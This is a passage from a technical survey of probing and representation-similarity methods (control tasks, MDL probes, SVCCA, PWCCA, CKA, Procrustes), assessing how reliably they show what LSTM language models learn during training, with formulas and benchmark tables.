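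Their results also weaken one reason for expecting lower layers to learn part of speech first. Even in the untrained LSTM, part-of-speech accuracy was more than three points higher from the first recurrent layer than from the second. Some of the lower layers' advantage on part of speech therefore comes from the architecture rather than training.

### Control tasks and memorised words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. Their control task gives every distinct word a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags, and keeps it fixed wherever the word occurs. For example, "these" might always be tagged as an adverb and "cats" as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy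 on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model built from two layers of LSTMs running in both directions. These are the results in percent for part-of-speech tags on its first recurrent layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
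| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 units gains 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. Like the probe in Saphra and Lopez, it has one ReLU layer and a softmax. This makes the explanation in their earlier draft plausible, but they didn't run a control task to confirm it.

Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's word embeddings. Linear probes for part of speech scored 96.6% on the second layer and 96.3% on the untrained network. On random tags, they scored 65.2% and 75.7%. Part-of-speech accuracy is almost equal, but word identity is much harder to read from the trained network, so the probe must be relying more on something else there. Hewitt and Liang infer that training produced properties that help to identify the part of speech.

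A similar exchange could happen inside one model as it trains, leaving the probe's accuracy curve flat. In the first epochs, the probe might rely on word identity. Later the hidden state might hold less about the exact word and more about its grammatical role, so the probe would reach the same accuracy using different information. Saphra describes a mechanism for part of this. Training places related words such as "philosophy" and "philosophical" close together, whereas random vectors keep all words far apart, so a probe can more easily memorise a tag for each. Running a control task on every checkpoint would show whether the exchange took place. The sign would be accuracy on random tags falling over 50 epochs while accuracy on real tags stayed level.

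### Information and ease of extraction

Not everyone accepted that a probe should be weak or selective. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the hidden state $R$ and the label $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the hidden state, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. On average, any probe's cross-entropy loss on new text is at least $H(T \mid R)$, so subtracting the loss from $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on the information the hidden state carries about the label. The best probe gives the tightest bound, so on this view there is no reason to prefer a simple one.

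Pimentel and colleagues themselves point out an awkward consequence of this argument. If every sentence produces different vectors, the vectors determine the sentence, so they contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. For an LSTM that reads from left to right, this applies to the words up to the current one. Two different passages will almost never give exactly the same hidden state, even in an untrained network, so a perfect probe would be equally accurate before training and at every epoch. When a probe's accuracy rises during training, the label has become easier to extract, but the amount of information has not changed.

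They also question part of speech as a test case. They compared BERT, a Transformer language model, with a control that keeps only the identity of each word. BERT gave a higher estimate of the information about part of speech in only five of eleven languages, because most words have one usual tag. A flat part-of-speech curve is unsurprising if a list of words and their usual tags is enough to tag most words correctly.

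This argument doesn't apply to topic labels. Most words occur in many articles, so memorising one topic for each word helps much less. The simplest explanation for the flat topic curves is that what the probe can extract plateaus early.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of how hard it is to extract a label. They count the bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In their online version, the sender divides the $n$ labels into blocks that end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. The first block goes out with a uniform code over the $K$ possible labels. A probe trained on everything sent so far then encodes each later block:

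$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right).$$

The vectors $x$ are the hidden states, the values $y$ are the labels, and $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples. A probe that becomes accurate after a few hundred examples gives a shorter code than one that needs a million, even if both end at the same accuracy.

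Voita and Titov compared probe accuracy with code length on ELMo and on a copy whose weights above the embeddings were random. In part-of-speech tagging, probes on the first layer reached 97.8% accuracy for the trained model and 95.7% for the random copy. The online code was 192 kilobits for the trained model and 294 for the random copy, over 50% longer. On ELMo's embedding layer, accuracy was lower for real tags (93.7%) than for random ones (96.3%), but the code for the random tags was still much longer. Accuracy was higher for ELMo's first recurrent layer than for its second with one random seed and lower with another, while the code lengths always gave the same order.

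Voita and Titov cite the LSTM study as evidence that standard probes are unsuitable for studying learning dynamics. Their own results suggest only that accuracy on a large labelled set is a poor measure to plot. Description length could have shown change across the same checkpoints, but how much is uncertain, because two checkpoints that have both seen at least 227 million tokens differ far less than a random network and a fully trained one.

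*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls. If so, Hewitt and Liang's random tags and Zhang and Bowman's random LSTM are two forms of the same check.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its new kind of probe reached 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation cannot contain the answers to a control task, and that any success on the task must therefore come from the probe.

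This objection matters less when comparing checkpoints. With the same probe at every epoch, a change in accuracy on random tags must come from the hidden states or from noise in training the probe, and either is informative. Control tasks are still in use. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one by giving each distinct word in a part-of-speech dataset a random tag, as Hewitt and Liang did.

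### The mathematics connecting probes and SVCCA

We can use CCA both to read a label out of a layer and to test whether the layer is organised like one trained to predict that label. The two uses differ in what we compare the language model with.

Let $A$ be the centred representation of a layer. Instead of a tagger's hidden states, compare it with a matrix $Y$ that has one column per label, with a 1 where the word has that label and a 0 elsewhere. After centring, any weighted combination of the columns of $Y$ takes a single value for each class. For a direction $Aw$ in the layer, the combination that correlates with it most strongly assigns each class the mean of $Aw$ over its words. The squared correlation is then the share of the direction's variance that lies between the classes:

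$$\rho^2 = \frac{w^\top \Sigma_{\text{between}}\, w}{w^\top \left(\Sigma_{\text{between}} + \Sigma_{\text{within}}\right) w}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma_{\text{between}}$ is the covariance of the class means, weighted by class size, and $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ is the covariance of the words around their own class mean. The two add up to $\Sigma_{AA}$.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a standard linear classifier, finds the directions that maximise the ratio $\lambda$ of between-class to within-class variance. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the expression above by the within-class variance gives $\rho^2 = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Since $\rho^2$ increases with $\lambda$, CCA and LDA choose the same directions. *Canonical Correlation Forests* (2015), which builds classifiers from CCA, states this equivalence and credits it to work going back to 1995. With 17 part-of-speech classes, there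 are at most 16 such directions because the centred columns of $Y$ sum to zero.

CCA against the labels is therefore a linear probe. CCA against a tagger's hidden states differs because the tagger's layer may keep a hundred directions or more, and only some of them concern the tag. *Joint association and classification analysis of multi-view data* (2018) analyzes CCA between two datasets that describe the same items. If the datasets share only class membership, CCA recovers the LDA directions. If they also share factors unrelated to class, CCA finds other directions as well. A language model and a tagger process the same words, so they share much besides the tags.

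SVCCA then averages over all of these directions. Suppose a tagger keeps 100 directions, 16 of them related to its labels, and a language model keeps at least as many. If the 16 correlate with the language model at 0.6 and the other 84 at 0.4, the score is 0.432. If the 16 alone rise to 0.9, the score reaches 0.48. If instead the 16 stay at 0.6 and the 84 rise to 0.5, the score reaches 0.516, a larger increase from a change unrelated to part of speech.

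Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, give a second form of the link, which starts from the probe. For any target $z$, with one number per word, let $\hat z_A$ and $\hat z_B$ be the best linear readouts of it from two layers. Draw $z$ at random, with uncorrelated values of equal variance for the different words. For layers of equal width $c$, they show that

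$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\langle \hat z_A, \hat z_B\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat z_A\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat z_B\|^2}} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\rho_i^2.$$

The mean squared canonical correlation is the average agreement between two linear probes over random labellings of the words. SVCCA truncates the representations first and averages the correlations without squaring them, so its score is close to this average but not identical. A part-of-speech probe uses one labelling that a linguist chose, while a similarity score averages over every labelling, nearly all of them meaningless. A high or rising score is therefore hard to attribute to any one category.

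The framework also allows an intermediate approach. Harvey and colleagues derive the agreement between readouts for any distribution of targets, and suggest that comparing readouts on one chosen task could suit researchers with a specific hypothesis. For the LSTM checkpoints, linear probes could read part of speech from a checkpoint and from the final model, and researchers could measure how well the two readouts agree. This would detect a change in which words the probe gets right even if its accuracy stayed the same.

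### Two cases where the methods disagree

Suppose one direction in a layer of 200 units separates nouns from verbs perfectly and accounts for 0.5% of the layer's variance, the average share for a direction in a layer of that width. A linear probe can tell every noun from every verb by putting a large enough weight on this direction.

Whether SVCCA keeps the noun–verb direction depends on how much variance the other directions hold. If 40 larger directions hold 2.48% each, they account for 99.2% of the variance. The 99% rule then discards the noun–verb direction, so the distinction can't affect the score. If the 40 hold 2.4% each and another 100 small directions hold 0.035% each, the rule keeps 113 directions, including the noun–verb direction. A perfect match on it then adds at most 0.009 to the mean correlation.

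Linear CKA also gives such a low-variance direction little weight. In the framework of Harvey and colleagues, CKA corresponds to linear readouts with a penalty on the size of their weights. Reading a low-variance direction takes large weights, so the penalty suppresses it. CCA instead corresponds to a penalty on the size of the readout's output, which treats low- and high-variance directions alike.

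In the second case, suppose the noun–verb direction has enough variance to survive the cut, and the layer keeps 50 directions. The noun–verb direction stays the same from epoch 5 to epoch 50, but at epoch 5 the other 49 correlate at only 0.3 with their final versions. The layer's similarity to its final state is therefore $(1 + 49 \times 0.3)/50 = 0.31$ at epoch 5, and it rises to 1 by epoch 50. A noun–verb probe has perfect accuracy throughout. Both the flat probe curve and the rising similarity curve are correct, because nouns and verbs stayed separable while nearly everything else in the layer changed.

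The pattern that Saphra and Lopez found looks like the second case, so it doesn't show that the probes failed. They prefer similarity partly because it takes each layer's role into account. In their example, a feedforward probe can extract a tag from a recurrent layer but not from the embeddings. The embeddings might still store the tag in a form that only a recurrent layer can interpret, so the probe's failure doesn't show that the tag depends on context. Comparing embeddings with embeddings avoids this problem. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions from one probe's failure, but it matters less for a probe that succeeds at every epoch, because success shows that the information is present in a form the probe can extract.

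### Neither method shows what the model uses

A language model can hold information that has no effect on its predictions. Saphra and Lopez mention a study of translation systems in which probes could often read the correct tense from the hidden states even when the systems produced the wrong tense.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes a more controlled way to separate what a model encodes from what its task requires. It starts from MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and keeps only examples that share one value of a linguistic property, such as past tense. Tense cannot help with the task because it never varies. If a probe can still recover tense from a model trained on this data, its success doesn't show that the task requires tense. According to Saphra's thesis, work on this question has found that probes often detect properties a model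 doesn't need.

Tagger similarity has the same limitation. A correlation between the language model's hidden states and a tagger's doesn't show that the model's predictions rely on the tags, because the softmax might not use any of the directions that the two networks share. To test this, a researcher would have to remove those directions from h2 at each checkpoint and measure how much the loss rises. If removing the part-of-speech directions raised the loss more than removing the topic directions at epoch 1, and the gap narrowed later, that would be direct evidence that the model relied on part of speech first.

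## Tests of whether the similarity measures can be trusted

A similarity score has no correct value to check against. Since 2019, several groups have therefore tested the measures on cases where they know roughly what the answer should be, such as two networks that differ only in their random seed. In the best-known of these tests, which used image networks, CKA did far better than SVCCA and PWCCA. On text the measures are much closer, and PWCCA sometimes does best. This matters for the LSTM studies, which compared representations of text and had far more words than units.

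### Too few inputs

The main theoretical objection to CCA is a theorem by Kornblith and colleagues. CCA is invariant to invertible linear transformations, and any similarity score with that invariance is the same for all full-rank representations once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs.

Let $A$ and $B$ be two representations with $N$ words and $d \ge N$ units, and suppose that the $N$ rows of each matrix are linearly independent. We can add $d-N$ rows to the bottom of each to get square, invertible matrices $A'$ and $B'$. The matrix $M = A'^{-1}B'$ is invertible and satisfies $A'M = B'$. The first $N$ rows of this equation are $AM = B$. So $B$ is an invertible linear map of $A$, and both must get the same score against any third representation. With 500 units and 400 words, a trained LSTM layer would get the same CCA score against a tagger as a table of random numbers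 would.

The theorem does not apply to the LSTM scores of Saphra and Lopez, because a layer would need about 191,000 units to reach the limit on their test corpus. Unrelated layers still score above zero by chance. Their expected mean squared correlation is $d/N$, but SVCCA averages the correlations without squaring them, which gives a higher score of about $0.85\sqrt{d/N}$ for layers of equal width when $N$ is much larger than $d$. With 200 kept directions and 191,000 words, that is 0.03. It rises to 0.09 if neighbouring hidden states are so alike that only one word in ten counts as a new observation. The scores of the shuffled-label networks already include this effect, because those networks process the same words.

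Small samples also inflate CKA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a problem that Thompson and colleagues pointed out in 2019: as the number of units per input grows, standard CKA tends towards 1 even for unrelated random matrices. For two independent Gaussian matrices of width $d$, the score is roughly

$$\frac{d}{N+d},$$

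which is 0.001 for 200 units and 191,000 words, but 0.84 for 4,096 units and 800 inputs. A corrected version of CKA, which can range from −1 to 1, removes the bias. Studies of large Transformers with a few hundred test questions need the correction, but a CKA analysis of the LSTM checkpoints could do without it.

### Matching layers across random seeds

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple test that compares copies of one architecture trained from different random initialisations. For any layer in one copy, a good measure should rate the layer in the same position in another copy as the most similar. They ran the test on ten copies of a 10-layer image classifier, leaving out the output layer, and on the encoders of ten Transformers trained to translate English into German.

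In the Transformers, each of the 12 sublayers applies four operations in turn, and the researchers repeated the test after each one. The table gives the percentage of layers that each measure matched correctly. SVCCA uses the 99% cut.

| Measure | Image classifier | Transformer, after layer normalisation | After scaling | After attention or feed-forward step | After residual connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
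| Mean CCA | 1.4 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| SVCCA | 9.9 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| Random guessing | 11.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

On the image classifier, SVCCA and PWCCA did no better than guessing, and changing SVCCA's truncation threshold did not help. This result was a major reason CKA became the default. On the Transformers, though, every measure did far better than guessing. PWCCA beat linear CKA after three of the four operations, and SVCCA beat it after two.

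The number of inputs per unit probably explains part of the difference. The first layer of the image classifier has 16,384 units (16 channels over a 32 by 32 grid), and the researchers scored it on 50,000 images. With that many images, two unrelated layers of that width would have a mean squared correlation of about 0.33. This chance level rises with the width of the wider layer, so plain CCA favours wide layers whether or not they correspond. The Transformer layers were all equally wide, and the researchers scored them on 75,804 tokens of text.

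The LSTM studies resemble the Transformer test much more than the image test. Their rows are also words, their recurrent layers are narrow relative to the sample, and Saphra and Lopez had more than twice as many tokens. The poor image results are therefore weak evidence against the LSTM scores. However, the Transformer results show a drawback of CCA's invariance. Attention and feed-forward sublayers differ in feature scale, and this difference recurs in every trained copy. CKA detected this difference after the scaling operation, while CCA gave identical scores before and after it.

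*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) reports a less favourable result for PWCCA on language models. It compares 12-layer BERT models that differ only in pretraining seed, averaging over five pairs. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer in its own model, so the seed had a larger effect than depth. CKA did better, with the two models' layer 7s closer to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or layer 10 of the same model.

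Saphra and Lopez had in effect run the same check on their LSTM, and SVCCA passed. Each layer was more similar to its counterpart in the second language model than to the other layers of its own model. The check was easier because their model has only an embedding layer and two recurrent layers to tell apart. But it tested the LSTM they were studying, with the score they used throughout.

### Whether scores follow changes in function

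Layer matching assumes that corresponding layers do the same job. Ding and colleagues wanted a test that depended less on intuition, so they asked whether a measure registers changes that affect what a network can do and ignores changes that do not. Besides PWCCA and linear CKA, they tested the orthogonal Procrustes distance, an older measure that rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and reports the remaining gap:

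$$\min_{R^\top R = I}\|B - AR\|_F^2 = \|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2 - 2\,\|A^\top B\|_*,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. They first centred each matrix and scaled it to norm 1.

One experiment deleted the principal components of a BERT layer, starting with the smallest, and recorded how many had to be deleted before the distance from the original layer, according to each measure, exceeded the typical distance between two models with different seeds. The experiment also trained a linear probe to classify the sentiment of film reviews, a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

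| Measure | Components deleted before the change was noticeable (last layer) | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75%, down from 80% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect a 17-point loss in accuracy because the few largest components dominate its score. PWCCA detected changes earliest, even though the test puts it at a disadvantage. It already gives large distances between models with different seeds, so a change has to be large to count as detectable.

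Ding and colleagues then turned both checks into a general procedure. They collected a set of representations, took the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference, and computed two numbers for each of the others: its distance from the reference and its difference from the reference in accuracy. The rank correlation between the two lists shows how well the measure follows function. These are Spearman correlations for the language models:

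| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | question-answer matching probe | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Pretraining seed and layer | sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS sentences | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both seeds | antonym stress test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
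| Both seeds | numerical stress test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes, which is near the top in most rows. The strongest evidence for a CCA-type measure is in the HANS row. HANS is a set of sentence pairs that models tend to get wrong if they rely on shared words. The 100 BERT models in that row had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but their accuracy on HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. PWCCA predicted these differences best, even though the measures were given only hidden states from ordinary sentences. For most layers, it was significantly better than the other two measures. A similarity score can therefore detect differences in behaviour that ordinary test accuracy misses, and some of the variation between seeds that looked like noise in the BERT layer test was of this kind.

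This gives some support for reading similarity curves alongside flat probe curves, but not for SVCCA in particular. The experiments did not include SVCCA's truncation step. They compared PWCCA with two unweighted forms of CCA, and PWCCA did far better.

Agreement with function is also an imperfect standard for judging a similarity measure. Klabunde and colleagues point out in their survey that two networks with the same outputs may use different representations, so a measure that reports a difference between them could be right. If the outputs differ, however, the representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the difference.

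### Changing CKA without changing the network

CKA's emphasis on large directions makes it possible to manipulate. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, considered a layer and a copy of it in which some of the inputs have moved a distance $c$ in one direction. Let $r$ be the fraction of inputs that stay put, with mean hidden state $\bar a_S$. They proved that, as $c$ grows, linear CKA between the layer and its copy tends to

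$$\frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{\|\bar a_S\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|a\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}, \qquad D = \frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the layer's principal components, so $D$ is a rough count of the directions the layer uses. If the representations of half the inputs do not move, the squared length of their mean is 1% of the average squared length, and $D$ is 25, then the limit is 0.05. The next layer could undo the whole change by removing one direction.

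They confirmed this with an image classifier. Moving the representations of one class of images, in a direction that left the classes just as separable, drove CKA towards 0, although a single linear classifier still labelled both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of one image out of 10,000 far enough also drove CKA towards 0. They then trained a network to keep its outputs while pushing the CKA scores between its layers to chosen values. Accuracy was 85.9% at the start, 85.5% after they made all the layers look alike, 85.4% after they made them look unalike, and 85.5% after they made the grid of scores form a picture of a Christmas tree. They found that the training had changed the scores by moving a group of images from one class away from the rest.

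Davari and colleagues say many of these transformations may not occur in practice, so they do not mean to cast doubt on CKA in general. They advise researchers to use several measures and to be especially careful with models whose training they did not control.

Plain CCA changes little under this manipulation. If a group of words moves along a direction $v$, every weighted combination of units at right angles to $v$ keeps its old values. A layer with 200 units therefore shares at least 199 directions with its altered copy, and their mean correlation is at least 0.995. SVCCA is less robust, because the move adds variance along $v$ and so changes which directions SVCCA keeps to explain 99% of the variance. Suppose 5% of the words move by ten times the typical distance of a hidden state from the mean. The total variance becomes 5.75 times as large, so SVCCA may now discard directions that held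 nearly 6% of the original variance, instead of 1%.

The output gate and the tanh in an LSTM keep every unit of a hidden state between −1 and 1, so no word's hidden state can move arbitrarily far from the others. Embeddings have no such bound. A CKA analysis of the LSTM checkpoints would therefore face a weaker form of the problem in h1 and h2 than Davari and colleagues' theorem suggests, and possibly the full problem in the embeddings.

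### A benchmark of 24 measures

Each of these studies tested a few measures on a few tasks, whereas *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) ran 24 measures through six tests, on 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two tests check whether less similar representations go with larger differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether a measure can separate groups of networks that should differ because the researchers randomised some of the training labels, planted misleading clues in the data or altered the training inputs. The last checks whether similarity falls as the distance between two layers of a network grows.

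No measure did well on every type of data. CKA, for example, ranked first on language but eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or distance correlation for language models, and found that CCA-type measures generally did worse than most other families. Their results for one language case, BERT fine-tuned on film reviews, are more mixed than the overall ranking. A score of 1 is perfect in every row.

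| Test | PWCCA | SVCCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows differences in accuracy | −0.33 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Follows differences in predicted probabilities | −0.32 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Separates networks by share of randomised labels | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Separates networks by reliance on planted clues | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Separates networks by altered training inputs | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
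| Falls with distance between layers | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

SVCCA and CKA score about the same on the first five tests. PWCCA does badly on all five, and in the second its result is in the wrong direction. The small sample may be largely responsible for PWCCA's poor results. The researchers used the validation set of the film reviews, which has 872 sentences, and took one vector of 768 numbers for each. Two unrelated layers of that shape would have a mean squared correlation of about 0.88, which leaves little room for real differences. SVCCA reduces this problem by truncating to fewer directions, and with 191,000 words PWCCA would not have it.

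The row on randomised labels is the closest to the shuffled-label networks of Saphra and Lopez, and SVCCA slightly outperforms CKA there. SVCCA does worst of the three on the distance between layers, which is relevant to any claim about how the layers of one model relate. Apart from the layer test, the benchmark uses only the last layer, and all its networks are classifiers, so it doesn't test how well a measure tracks a language model through training.

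### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares CKA with model stitching, which tests functional similarity by joining the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and measuring how well the combined network performs. The paper also computes CKA on artificial images that the first network represents in the same way as real ones. On two image datasets, these CKA scores sometimes deviated considerably from the stitching results. The paper also describes CKA values as harder to interpret because they have no intuitive meaning.

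Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 800 reasoning problems, and added two models with at least 70 billion as a check on scale. Average CKA between models was higher on hard problems, which at most four of the 14 solved (0.897), than on easy ones, which at least ten solved (0.830). Mathematics problems showed the opposite pattern. CKA was also higher when both models in a pair were wrong (0.959) than when both were right (0.897), and higher between models with random weights (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612). Usama and Chang conclude that the similarity mostly reflects how networks process the same input, not shared reasoning.

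These scores need the sample-size correction, since the formula Usama and Chang give is standard linear CKA and several of their models have layers about 4,096 units wide. Unrelated Gaussian matrices of that width would score 0.84 on 800 inputs, close to the figure for random models. Real layers spread their variance less evenly, so the bias is probably smaller, but it could still account for much of the 0.864. It can't account for the gap between hard and easy problems, because those groups contained 201 and 224 problems and the expected difference in bias is less than 0.01. A second measure, based on which problems are nearest neighbours in each model, gave the same order.

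### The LSTM conclusions most at risk

Sample size is the smallest concern for the recurrent layers. It is a larger concern for the embeddings because words repeat, but not for changes in the embeddings' scores between epochs.

Claims that rest on the shape of one curve are the most secure. When Saphra and Lopez compare successive checkpoints with one fixed topic network, the words, the network and the layer width all stay the same, so a constant bias can shift the whole curve but cannot change its shape. The long rise in topic similarity at h2 and the fall in similarity at the embeddings are both findings of this type. However, the number of directions that SVCCA keeps from the language model can change between epochs, which is a minor concern for a long trend but a serious one for a small feature, such as the slight dip in part-of-speech similarity at h2. Reporting the number of kept directions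 at each epoch would show whether it jumps when the curve dips.

The order in which layers settle is less certain, because inferring it requires comparing curves from two layers that may distribute their variance differently. h2's slight lead over h1 needs to be confirmed with PWCCA or Procrustes, since changing only the averaging rule changed the pattern in a deeper LSTM studied by Morcos and colleagues.

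The ranking of the taggers is the result most open to doubt. It puts scores against a 17-class part-of-speech network and a 100-class topic network on one scale, but each network may keep a different number of directions, and SVCCA averages over the smaller number in each comparison. None of the tests above checks whether scores against such different references are comparable. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) adjusts data directly to maximise each score and finds that what counts as a good score varies with the measure and the dataset, which is a reason to doubt that they are comparable.

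The same problem affects the finding that the language model resembles the topic network trained on shuffled labels more than the one trained on real labels. The two topic networks have the same architecture, training text and number of classes, but a network that learns real topics may concentrate its variance in fewer directions than one that memorises random labels. Rescoring both at variance cutoffs of 90%, 95% and 99% would show how much the result depends on the cutoff.

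A second remedy is to remove the similarity that comes from the shared input. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) does this for CKA by using regression to adjust for how similar the inputs are to each other. The LSTM study uses shuffled-label networks for a similar purpose, but they give a separate baseline for each label set instead of correcting the score.

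The evidence still supports the weaker form of the claim that part of speech comes before topic. Part-of-speech similarity at h2 levels off while topic similarity is still rising, and comparing the shapes of the two curves does not require the scores to share a scale. A shared scale is needed, however, to claim that the model is most similar to the part-of-speech network.

No one seems to have published a rerun of Saphra and Lopez's analysis with PWCCA, CKA or Procrustes. The closest work is by Morcos and colleagues, who scored other LSTMs with several measures but compared each layer only with its own final state and used no taggers. A rerun would need the original checkpoints or a newly trained model, but once the hidden states were saved, the extra scores would take little computation.

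## Evidence from gradients and from controlled training experiments

Probes and similarity scores both use hidden states saved at checkpoints. Saphra and Lopez also studied the gradients that train the model, and they trained LSTMs on artificial text in which they controlled how often short and long patterns appeared. Both results fit the view that LSTMs learn local patterns first, but neither directly tests whether LSTMs learn part of speech before topic. Raghu and colleagues intervened in training by freezing layers early, but only in image networks.

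### Gradient concentration

When a language model in training reaches the next word, the softmax passes a gradient back to h2. It has one number per unit, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that unit's output changed. Saphra and Lopez measured how far this gradient is confined to a few units with its concentration:

$$c(v) = \frac{\|v\|_2}{\|v\|_1}.$$

Concentration is the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) divided by the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values). It is 1 for (1, 0, 0, 0), where both norms are 1, and 0.5 for four equal values of 0.5, where the L2 norm is 1 and the L1 norm is 2. The vector (3, 1, 0, 0) lies between them at 0.79. The minimum for $n$ units is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.07 for the 200 units of h2, and a gradient with 200 normally distributed values would score about 0.09.

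Saphra and Lopez interpret a concentrated gradient as one that mainly modifies a few specific pathways, such as a unit that responds to parentheses. The formula for the gradient allows a more exact interpretation. Let $u_w$ be the weights that turn h2 into a score for word $w$, let $p_w$ be the probability the model gives that word, and let $x$ be the word that actually comes next. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h^2} = \sum_w p_w u_w - u_x = (1-p_x)\,(\bar u - u_x),$$

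where $\bar u$ is the average weight vector of all the other words, weighted by their probabilities. The factor $1-p_x$ changes the length of the gradient but not its concentration. A concentrated gradient therefore means that the weights of the next word differ from those of its likeliest rivals in only a few units, and this can happen whether the model predicts the word well or badly.

Unlike CCA, concentration also depends on the individual units. Rotating h2 and its softmax weights together could spread a gradient confined to one unit across all 200.

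### Closed and open word classes

In their 2018 workshop paper, Saphra and Lopez took each word, averaged the gradient concentration over the places where it was the next word, and correlated these averages with word frequency. Frequent words had more concentrated gradients, and the correlation grew during training. Gradients for frequent closed-class words, such as pronouns and prepositions, were highly concentrated from the start and soon stabilised, while those for frequent open-class words, such as nouns and verbs, kept becoming more concentrated.

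They proposed that closed-class words shape the network early because they clearly signal syntax, and that open-class words matter more later because they help model topic. In the follow-up, *Sparsity Emerges Naturally in Neural Language Models* (2019), which is also chapter 6 of Saphra's thesis, Saphra and Lopez drop the reference to topic and attribute the later rise to the need to predict specific words. This explanation is safer because they did not measure topic in the gradients in either paper.

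The follow-up also checked several simpler explanations:

- **Frequency.** Closed-class words are more frequent on average. Saphra and Lopez therefore also compared 120 words from each group with similar average frequencies, and report that gradients for function words are more concentrated even after controlling for frequency.
- **Concentrated activations.** The concentration of h2's own output did not correlate with the frequency of the next word, so the pattern is specific to the gradient.
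- **Smaller gradients.** If the model were simply more confident about common words, their gradients would have much smaller L1 norms. The correlation between L1 norm and frequency was weaker than −0.1.

The frequency control is imperfect because a correlation with frequency depends on the spread of frequencies, and two samples with the same average frequency can have different spreads. The plateau for closed-class words is also in a correlation, so the gradients may still have been changing. The correlation would stay flat if the gradients for every closed-class word became more concentrated by the same amount at each epoch.

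Saphra and Lopez offer other explanations that don't involve learning syntax first. Common words might act as prototypes around which the model groups rarer ones, or common words might depend mostly on the last few words, so that their gradients involve fewer units.

They also measured how the concentration of activations correlated with the frequency of the word the model had just read. The correlation rose quickly at h1 and more slowly later, and it eventually became higher in the embeddings than at h1. The layer nearest the input was therefore not the first to develop this correlation.

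A gradient also doesn't show what an update achieves. Saphra cites a 2019 study by Lan and colleagues, who divided the change in training loss at each step among the parameters:

$$L(\theta_{t+1}) - L(\theta_t) \approx \sum_i \big(\nabla L(\theta_t)\big)_i\,\big(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\big)_i.$$

Only a little over half of the parameters helped lower the loss at any given step. Measuring the loss separately for closed-class and open-class words at each checkpoint would be a simpler test of which class the model learns to predict first.

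### A long-distance rule in artificial text

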